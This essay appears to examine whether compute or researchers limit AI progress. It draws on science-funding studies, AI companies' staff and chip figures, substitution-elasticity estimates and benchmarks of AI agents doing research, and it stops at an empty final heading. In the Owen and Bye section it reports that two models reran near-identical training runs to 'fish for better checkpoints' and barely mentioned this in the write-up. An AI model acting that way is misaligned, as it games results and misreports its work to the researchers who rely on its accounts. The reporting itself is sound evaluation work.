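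None of this evidence comes from assigning laboratory budgets at random. Here too, more capable scientists attract more money, and some kinds of research cost more than others. A scientist who keeps thousands of mice will need more money per paper than one who analyzes existing data, even if both spend it equally well. Treating $400,000 as the right amount for every field would therefore be unwise.

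The studies also do not establish why returns decline. One explanation is that a laboratory head has limited time to choose problems and supervise people. If so, a field could avoid the decline by adding laboratories with equally good heads. So even if a laboratory gets only 50% more output from twice the members, λ is not necessarily below 1 for the field as a whole.

Data on overheads give a rough indication of whether better facilities help. US universities charge the government a percentage on top of each grant to pay for buildings, utilities and administration, and this rate varies by university. *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH* covers 5,143 grants from the National Institute of Mental Health, worth $9.85 billion. Projects at universities with higher rates had slightly better results, with 0.3 more publications for each 10% increase in the rate. But those universities may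 also have better scientists, which could explain all of this small difference.

### When instruments become cheap

A sudden fall in the price of an instrument shows whether its cost had been holding researchers back. In November 2010 Microsoft began to sell the Kinect, a motion sensor for its video game console, for about $150. Within days, hobbyists had connected it to an ordinary computer. Engineers who studied how machines perceive movement could now use it for work that had previously required costly equipment and specialized skill.

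Jeffrey Furman and Florenta Teodoridis studied how Microsoft's Kinect, a motion-sensing device, affected researchers in computer science and electrical engineering. It increased the number of ideas they produced and led them to explore topics further from their earlier work. The effect was stronger among people who had never published on motion sensing than among those already in the field. Microsoft had designed the device for games, so its arrival was unrelated to how well the research was going.

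The sensor replaced some of the researchers' own labor by automating tasks that had required expert knowledge. It also complemented their ideas, since people with something to try could now afford to try it. Equipment can thus substitute for one kind of research work and complement another, and a single elasticity of substitution for all research will hide the difference.

A second case is a set of NIH agreements in the late 1990s that made it cheaper and easier for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice. Fiona Murray and her co-authors found that new researchers entered the field and that the research became more varied. The agreements did not reduce the number of new strains scientists created, as they might have if scientists had been creating strains for the right to restrict access to them.

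Both cases resemble the fields whose star scientists had died, where newcomers also brought in ideas from elsewhere. An expensive instrument may limit how much existing researchers can do and also keep out people who would use it differently. Here too, though, some of the gain was presumably a loss to other fields.

The same caution applies to very large instruments such as synchrotrons, which produce intense X-rays for examining materials and molecules. Baruffaldi and Gaessler cite a study which found that research output rose in the area around a British synchrotron after it opened, but some of that work might otherwise have taken place near another machine. They also cite evidence that shared collections of biological materials make it easier for scientists to build on earlier studies. Sharing could be a cheap way to reduce the losses that follow a laboratory fire, but scientists who have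 spent 14 years on a set of strains will want something in return for sharing them.

In AI research, experimental compute is more like a specialized scientific instrument than a university building, because researchers need some of it to test almost every idea. Waldinger's finding that lost facilities did little lasting harm may therefore not apply. The laboratory disasters are a closer comparison, though an imperfect one. Chips are generic by Baruffaldi and Gaessler's definition, since companies buy them, and scientists who lost generic equipment recovered once they could replace it. But if a company's AI researchers multiplied faster than its chips, manufacturers might be unable to supply enough chips at any price. The software and data that a company's researchers have built up over years are the equivalent of a mouse strain, but they are much easier to protect because the company can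 keep copies in several places. Chips are therefore the equipment most likely to hold back AI research, even though scientists in other fields have usually been able to replace generic equipment.

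## What AI companies' staff, spending and computing power show

AI companies decide every year how much to spend on researchers and how much on chips. Their choices give some indication of which they find harder to do without, but companies publish little, so outsiders estimate most of the figures.

### How fast staff and chips have grown

The leading AI companies roughly doubled or tripled their staff each year between 2023 and 2025, according to an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The estimate counts all employees, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate.

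Computing power grew faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold increase in two years. If OpenAI's staff grew at the industry's rate, its computing power per employee grew two- to fourfold over the same period. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The figure for DeepMind is very uncertain, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses.

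Some of the new chips went to serving customers rather than to research. OpenAI used the larger share of its compute for research and training in 2024, but in 2025 it split its compute about evenly between that work and serving customers. Its spending on compute for research and development (R&D) still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### Where the research compute goes

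OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. About a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of models it released or announced, and the rest went to basic research, experiments and other preparatory work.

Epoch AI took the total from press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last three months of the year. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs itself. The most expensive run produced GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI assumes it used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. These ranges imply a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of the total, so most of the compute must have gone elsewhere.

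Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed similar figures when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared them with OpenAI. The last column below shows all other R&D compute spending divided by spending on final runs.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
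| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on a single video model, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, the share could be as low as 12%. The table also overstates how much computation the experiments involved, because a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer calculations than a dollar spent on a final run. Chips sit idle between tests and while researchers look for errors.

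Spending shares are also used to weight each input's contribution to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute made up the rest, 10% more staff would raise research effort by about 3%, and 10% more compute would raise it by about 7%. This again assumes that managers divide the money well, and it holds only for small changes. The effect of a hundredfold increase in researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

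A disruption at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that its researchers had more experiments to run than their chips could handle. The company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work the company tracked. Researchers moved most of those chips to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, so total use fell by only about 2%. If the researchers had been short of ideas, more chips would have sat idle. But the replacement experiments may have been less valuable, and OpenAI did not report their results.

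### Inferring substitution from what companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies' purchases changed with prices. Over the past decade, the price of compute fell steeply compared with researchers' pay. If compute can replace researchers, companies should have shifted their budgets toward compute. If the two are complements, companies should have bought more compute but spent a smaller share of their budgets on it, because extra chips are of little use without people.

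To turn this into an estimate, Whitfill and Wu combine research compute K and staff H into research effort with a standard formula:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ (gamma) sets the weight of compute. Let w be the wage and p the price of a unit of compute. At the lowest cost, the extra research from one more unit of each input is proportional to its price:

[γ/(1−γ)] · (H/K)^(1/σ) = p/w

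Solving for K/H and taking logarithms gives a straight line whose slope is σ:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 company-years, although the date ranges they list add up to 25. They compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies would not affect the result. Headcounts came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They had reliable wages from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and filled the gaps with job postings and salary websites. They used chip rental prices for the cost of compute.

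No company had published its research compute over time, so Whitfill and Wu took Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each company's models and assumed that research compute was always a third of that.

They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. At that value, a company that initially spends equally on both would raise its research effort about 4.6-fold if it had ten times as many researchers and the same compute.

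However, if researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the best current models, each experiment takes more compute as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x · K/T

T is the compute used for training, and x describes how well small tests predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. In practice, this change adds T to the fitted equation, which lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, ten times as many researchers would add nothing unless the company also ran more experiments.

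Errors in the data are unlikely to explain this gap. After Whitfill and Wu allowed for them, the standard errors were 0.66 for the raw-compute estimate and 0.42 for the near-frontier estimate. The two estimates are on opposite sides of 1, each roughly two and a half standard errors away.

The same company history can support both results. Suppose a made-up company triples its staff, its research compute and its largest training run both grow 100-fold, and the price of compute falls to a quarter while wages stay the same. Compute per employee rises 33-fold in response to a fourfold change in relative prices. That implies a σ of about 2.5, because the company spends a much larger share of its budget on the input that became cheaper.

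But a near-frontier experiment now takes 100 times as much compute and costs 25 times as much. The company runs as many of these experiments as before, with three times the staff. Experiments per employee have therefore fallen only to a third despite the much higher price, which implies a σ of about 0.3. The company paid far more for experiments instead of replacing them with people. So compute looks like a substitute if researchers need a certain amount of computation, but a complement if they need a certain number of near-frontier experiments.

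Whitfill and Wu support the near-frontier version by pointing out that adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate of σ enormously, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. This is a good reason to doubt the figure of 2.58, but it doesn't establish that −0.10 is correct, since both versions could be wrong.

Another reason to doubt the σ estimate of 2.58 is that companies had reasons besides falling prices to buy more compute. During the same decade, they learned that larger models work better, and investors gave them the money to build such models. Both developments would have raised compute per employee even at constant prices, but the method attributes the increase to the price change, which would make the estimate of σ too high.

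The estimates also use headcounts, which treat all employees as alike and so can't show the effect of researchers' quality. If better researchers need fewer experiments to reach the same result, raising quality could reduce the compute needed even where hiring more people of the same ability would not.

### Testing the one-third assumption

The assumption that research compute is a third of training compute came from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The reports Epoch AI relied on gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which makes research spending for 2024 $2 billion, or two thirds of training spending. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes research from training.

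The $3 billion figure for training must also include much more than final runs, which cost only about $500 million. Whitfill and Wu applied the ratio to estimates of the compute used to train published models, which leave out most of the experiments. They therefore assumed 33 cents of research compute for every dollar of final training. The later figures imply $9.40 for OpenAI, about 28 times as much. They imply 21 times as much for Z.ai and 10 times as much for MiniMax, which was not in Whitfill and Wu's sample.

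An error of this size would not affect the estimate of σ if it were the same every year. The estimate is the slope of the fitted line, and multiplying all of a company's research compute by 28 moves the line up without changing its slope. But the ratio seems to have risen recently. OpenAI's R&D compute spending nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the final training run of GPT-5 used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. If the ratio also rose before 2024, the raw-compute estimate of 2.58 is too low. The near-frontier estimate could be wrong in either direction.

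The near-frontier estimate depends far more on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. If that is true, every company must have been able to run the same number of near-frontier experiments each year since 2014. Training compute is already on the other side of the equation, so headcount is the only variable left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount hardly varied with the relative price of staff. This is evidence about experiments only if their number really was constant, and Whitfill and Wu concede that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

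Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. I would give the findings very little weight in either direction. Companies could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing what they spent on experiments each year.

### Algorithms that help most at large scale

The sources of better algorithms also help show how much compute matters. One study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and co-authors, later examined where such gains came from by removing individual innovations from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Together with published estimates for other innovations, these tests explained less than a 100-fold improvement.

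Most of the missing improvement came from the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute, so tests on small models hardly reveal it. Cunningham and colleagues report that efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over eleven years, these rates compound to about 90-fold and 24,000-fold.

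This makes algorithmic efficiency (A) a less reliable measure of what researchers have achieved. Suppose an old design needs twice as much compute as a new one at small scale, and that ratio doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 1,000 times the scale, the old design needs 16 times as much. The new design's advantage has grown eightfold without any new idea, because the company bought more chips. An economist who divided the growth in efficiency by the growth in researchers would wrongly credit the researchers with that eightfold gain. If AI systems took over research while the stock of chips stayed fixed, this source of progress would disappear.

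But researchers do not always need large machines to discover an algorithm. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett cataloged 36 innovations used to train two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. Among the innovations that used substantial compute, the amount used to develop them doubled every year.

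A list of successful ideas leaves out the compute that researchers used on ideas that failed. Counting innovations also gives a small improvement the same weight as the Transformer, so half of the innovations could account for much less than half of the progress. The Transformer's inventors at Google trained the original models in 2017 on one machine with eight chips, but most of its value appeared only when companies trained far larger models. A laboratory with many AI researchers and few chips might therefore find important ideas without being able to tell which of its thousands of candidates were important.

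### Companies with fewer chips

If ideas could fully replace compute, a company with excellent researchers and few chips should keep up with richer competitors. The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to do so in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much compute to train as o1, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

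DeepSeek's researchers developed original methods that save compute. But o1 had already shown that such a model was possible, and several other companies produced their own within months, some of them also with several times less compute. R1 is therefore better evidence of how little compute a company needs to reproduce a discovery than of how little it needs to make one.

Companies with few chips can also train their models on the answers of a competitor's model, a practice called distillation. MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude in this way, according to an Anthropic disclosure cited by Denain and Wu. A model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that learned from R1's answers scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition test, against 79.8% for R1 itself. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained the same way scored 28.9%. Epoch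 AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. Another company must also have paid to train the original model, so distillation is poor evidence that researchers can do without compute.

Companies behind the frontier still have to run experiments, even when they copy the leaders. Denain and Wu expected them to learn from the leaders which ideas work and spend more of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but both spent several times as much on other R&D compute as on final training.

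Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't fully make up for the shortfall. It notes that many of the most notable innovations, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which have a lot of compute. But the companies with the most chips also pay the most for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A company with ten times the compute may therefore also have better researchers, and its success could come from either the compute or the researchers.

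US export controls are closer to a natural experiment, because they restrict Chinese companies' access to chips for reasons unrelated to the ability of their researchers. Chinese models have remained behind American ones, as one would expect if compute matters. However, Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, and distilling American models gives them some of the benefit of American compute. Nobody knows how much compute the controls have denied them, so it is hard to infer how much progress a given loss of chips prevents.

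### When one input grows faster than the rest

Across the whole field, too, staff, computing power and algorithmic efficiency have grown together, which makes the effects of staff and computing power hard to separate. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year, computing power 3.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the return to research (r) is 1.2 when only staff matters and 0.88 when only computing power does.

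The choice of efficiency measure makes an even larger difference. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when it includes every stage of training, which would make r 2.1. Gundlach and co-authors' rate for small models would make it 0.37. Each value of r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, as the equation requires when growth is this fast.

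In 2026 the computing power that AI companies use to run coding agents began to grow much faster than their other research inputs. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software on their own, and researchers at these companies now give them much of their programming. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not say how large the share had become. Since it can't exceed 100%, it must have been at most 1% at the start, and it could still be small.

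OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Over 250 working days a year, $600 a day comes to $150,000, compared with a salary of roughly $350,000 for a junior researcher. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower.

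OpenAI's agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a member of its research staff worked. This measures running time, and an agent may accomplish much more or much less in a day than a person. The agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs, and high-level planning was a very small part of their output. If progress did not speed up, a shortage of good judgment could be the reason as easily as a shortage of chips.

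OpenAI found that researchers who run experiments ran a record number each, on average, in August 2026, but it acknowledges that its available compute had also grown significantly. A better test would compare how fast algorithmic efficiency grew before and after the agents arrived. If efficiency improved much faster while staff and chips kept growing at their earlier rates, AI labor would be the likely cause. Cunningham and colleagues warn that outside estimates of the compute used to train new models have been uncertain since 2024, so for now only the companies have the data for a reliable comparison.

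## Experiments with AI systems as researchers

Outsiders lack the companies' data, but they can have an AI system do research and measure what it achieves. Such a test can separate inputs that move together in human laboratories, where nobody can raise a scientist's ability and leave everything else unchanged. An experimenter can switch to a better model, run more copies of the same one, or add chips, while holding the other two inputs constant. The experimenter can also run the same model on the same problem several times to see how much of the result is luck, which doesn't work with a person because they would remember the first attempt.

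### Research taste measured in saved compute

Ability is the easiest input to vary, because companies release new models every few months. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares 20 models with human experts on research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. It tests only experiment design and interpretation, using eight problems from AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

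Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight problems secret so that no model can learn the answers, but they published a similar problem that they did not use. The researcher must pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) of web text to train a small language model, from a messy pool ten times as large in nine languages. The score is the model's average performance across the languages, so Zulu, with only 12 million tokens in the pool, counts as much as Chinese, with 1.5 billion. The researcher must decide how often to repeat the Zulu text and how strictly to filter the rest, and testing each guess takes chip time.

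The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, programs it, runs it and reports the result. Differences between models therefore come from how they choose and interpret experiments, not from their programming. Each attempt is limited to five days in total and 40 hours on a single H100 chip, which runs one experiment at a time. Thinking time doesn't count toward the 40 hours.

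Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same budgets and AI programmer, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt on each problem became the benchmark.

This definition measures taste by how much compute it saves. If the best expert reaches a score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, while Opus 4.8 had 0.84 and GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including wages.

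The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled every three months. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because gains on a problem get harder to find. If each doubling of compute raises a score by 10%, for example, a model whose score is always 10% above the expert's will match the expert's final score in half the time. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 therefore means that it reaches the expert's result sooner, not that its work is 2.3 times as good. That speed is valuable to a company that is short of chips, but less so to one that needs a result nobody has achieved.

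The saving is also measured in hours on one chip. A laboratory that runs many chips at once would not necessarily need only half as many, because a researcher who runs experiments one after another can learn from each before designing the next.

To look for original ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None of these, nor any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts, contained a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions contained nothing new either, so the result doesn't show that the models were less original than the experts. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% altered a known component. With forty hours on one chip, people and models may simply do better by using what is already known.

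Unlike the models, the best experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, with a multiplier of 1.68, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

### Choosing a problem and recognizing an answer

Each TasteVal problem comes with a clear goal and a quick, reliable score, whereas human researchers usually have to decide for themselves what is worth studying and what would count as success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The figures for hidden scoring are probably too low, because the experts had been able to see their scores. Four problems are also too few to rule out chance, but a drop of about half is large enough to matter.

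Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, went further and removed the score. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to pay for the model, and additional credits for chips to answer each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

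The agent did all the engineering without help, and its initial ideas resembled those of the human researchers. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated the weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized its drafts, it added caveats instead of changing its approach. In both cases it stopped with more than half its model budget unspent, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped.

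The same model, Opus 4.8, nearly matched the best experts on TasteVal, so the difference in results is more likely to come from the kind of work than from the model's general ability. But the graders judged only two papers, knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they found nearly all the same failures.

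Matching a human discovery is a more objective test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI system had 3,000 chip-hours, 75 times the TasteVal budget, and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol adapted older methods and achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

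Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Such reruns use compute without adding to knowledge, and a person then has to take time to find out which results are real.

The comparison is harsh in that its target is a human method that became famous because it worked, and most human teams with 3,000 chip-hours would presumably not have found it either. But failing to think of the method can't fully explain the AI systems' results, because newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of it and got the highest score, though still below the original.

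There is less evidence about how well models choose research directions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to rate proposals for AI safety research, all written by an AI system, and to discuss their disagreements. They kept 92 pairs in which researchers strongly preferred one proposal. Other researchers would pick the same proposal about 77% of the time. Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time, and most models did little better than chance, though the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers was not necessarily wrong.

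*TASTE* gave models ready-made proposals. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had to find its own questions and wrote five complete papers without research advice from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favorable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty.

Anthropic describes its own research very differently. In June 2026, the company said that humans made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about research direction, according to The Decoder, a news site. Both accounts could be true. If a person chooses a project and Claude then chooses the next 19 experiments, the person has made 5% of the decisions, including the most important one. Anthropic limited its claim to incremental work between major shifts in approach.

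### Replacing experiments with thought

A laboratory with many AI researchers and few chips would want them to think longer before each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with Opus 5.0, keeping its chip time constant. They ran it at three levels of reasoning effort, then added a version that had to keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting for the next result. Efficiency rose at every step. The last version was 1.38 times as efficient as the same model at its normal maximum effort, so it needed about 28% less chip time for the same result. The total cost of a run rose by 53%. The 95% interval for that efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.

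With more time to think, Opus 5.0 read more of the literature, wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance when to abandon an experiment. Good predictions save computing power, because an experiment whose outcome is already known doesn't need to be run. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models predict results on 1,173 experiments, giving them the results of earlier experiments and asking for the next score. Randomness in training limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models have closed about half the gap between that limit and the accuracy of guessing that the score will stay the same. At the present rate of improvement, they would close 90% of it around 2030.

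*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that better choices save compute. Foster and colleagues modified an agent that repeatedly proposes a change to a program, runs it and builds on the best result so far. The modified version proposes 15 changes at a time, compares them in a knockout tournament and runs only the winner. The same small model proposed and compared the changes, and both versions had 24 hours on one chip for each of 20 problems. The modified version matched the original's final score in 14.9 hours, a speedup of 1.6 times.

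Another version ran five-minute pilot experiments before choosing. The pilots used up chip time, so it took 15.5 hours to reach the same point, but it ended with a higher score. The ordinary agent scored 0.684, the one that only reasoned 0.711 and the one with pilots 0.729, on a scale where 1 is the best result published before the test.

Foster and colleagues also tested how well an agent would do if it always chose the best candidate. They ran all 15 candidates at every step and counted only the time for the best one. That agent scored 0.748. The version with pilots had already obtained about 70% of the gain possible from perfect choices, so going much further would require better proposals. The differences are modest, since a randomly chosen run with either method beat a randomly chosen ordinary run about 59% of the time, and the lower end of the interval is barely above 50%.

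In a separate test on pairs of candidate programs, leading models that only read the code and earlier results picked the better candidate 65% to 67% of the time. With five minutes of pilot experiments, the figure rose to 79%, but extending the pilots to four hours raised it only to 84%. A little compute thus improved the choices well beyond what reasoning alone achieved, while further compute added much less. In economic terms, thought and experiments look like complements when there are almost no experiments and like closer substitutes once there are some, so a single elasticity of substitution (σ) may not describe both situations.

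### People, models and chips in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two minutes. Because the goal and the hardware stay the same, the contest is a rare chance to compare the cost of human and AI progress.

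METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, first estimated the cost of improvements made by people. Two leading contestants said they had spent about 140 hours on six improvements, which together saved 9.8% of the training time. METR combined this with estimates based on the code of other entries and arrived at roughly 16 hours per 1% gain, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The figure is uncertain and probably too low, because it leaves out much of the background research that inspired the entries.

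The cost of each 1% gain in training speed stayed about the same while training became twice as fast. In the economists' equation, that would put φ close to 1, far above the estimates for the whole economy, but METR doubts the pattern would hold over a wider range. Chips were a small part of the expense. One of the two contestants said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their entries.

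METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on a record from March 2026. It expresses the results as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would achieve the same improvement as the agent. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

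These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people could achieve 1% for $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would be only $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. The ranking of the two best models also changes at the lower figure. Experiments took up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, whereas the human contestants had mainly spent their own time. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments of settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the agents' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The agents replaced human thought with computation to some extent, but this was expensive, partly because of what METR describes as its own wasteful setup.

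Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger experiment from August 2026, with 153 runs by 18 models. It used a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. They had eight H200 chips and no internet access, and they did not know the methods behind the record. The table shows how much of the gap between the starting program and the record some of the agents closed.

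| Model | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed in best run | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 27% | 2.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Ability and compute both made a difference. Fable 5 doubled its gain by running almost nine times as long. Opus 4.8 took three days to get about as far as Fable 5 got in one, so using the better model had roughly the same effect as tripling the chip time. These ratios are very rough, because two runs of the same model can differ by 54 steps after a day, or about 8% of the gap, and because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs and continued only the most promising.

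Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared all the models at an equal number of experiments or an equal amount of generated text, so their advantage did not come only from doing more. Almost every model found the same useful ideas, but the stronger models repeated tests with borderline results, kept small gains until they could confirm them, and retried rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, and sometimes mistook their own programming errors for flaws in the idea. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

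### Adding more agents

Starting more copies of an AI researcher is easy, but experiments that measure how much the extra copies add are hard to find. None of the tests above varied only the number of agents while keeping the model and chips the same. Kirgis and colleagues mention an experiment in which several agents worked in parallel on using a weaker model to train a stronger one, and did better than people in a limited comparison. We can't tell from that result alone whether half as many agents would have done just as well.

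Foster and colleagues' agents come closest to a test of adding researchers without adding chips, since proposing 15 changes for a single chip resembles having 15 researchers share one machine. An agent that picked one of the 15 at random would do no better on average than if it had made only one proposal. Larger sets of proposals helped because the agent could usually tell which were promising. So more AI researchers could speed up work on a fixed number of chips, but only to the extent that they can tell which ideas are promising.

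Copies may also duplicate each other's work, which is what λ measures. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, a second run will mostly find the same ones. METR gives this as one reason agents can beat people on a small budget but fall behind on a large one. Using different models will have limited benefit if nearly all of them find the same ideas, as they did in Prime Intellect's runs. Foster and colleagues found only a small benefit from combining the judgments of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best single model picked the better of two programs 67.4% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a majority vote and 69.4% for an AI arbiter that read all three models' arguments.

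Adding chips can make each agent busier. When METR gave agents four machines instead of one and let them run experiments simultaneously, the agents spent money on reasoning roughly twice as fast because they waited less for results. They also seemed slightly more ambitious. These were informal observations, not results from a controlled test.

A proper experiment would give one, four and 16 copies of a model the same eight chips and a week to work on the same problem, then repeat everything with 32 chips. If 16 copies clearly beat one copy only with 32 chips, agents and compute are complements. If they do so with either number of chips, extra agents can make up for a shortage of compute. The experimenter would need to run each combination several times because luck affects the results so much.

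### Small tests and frontier research

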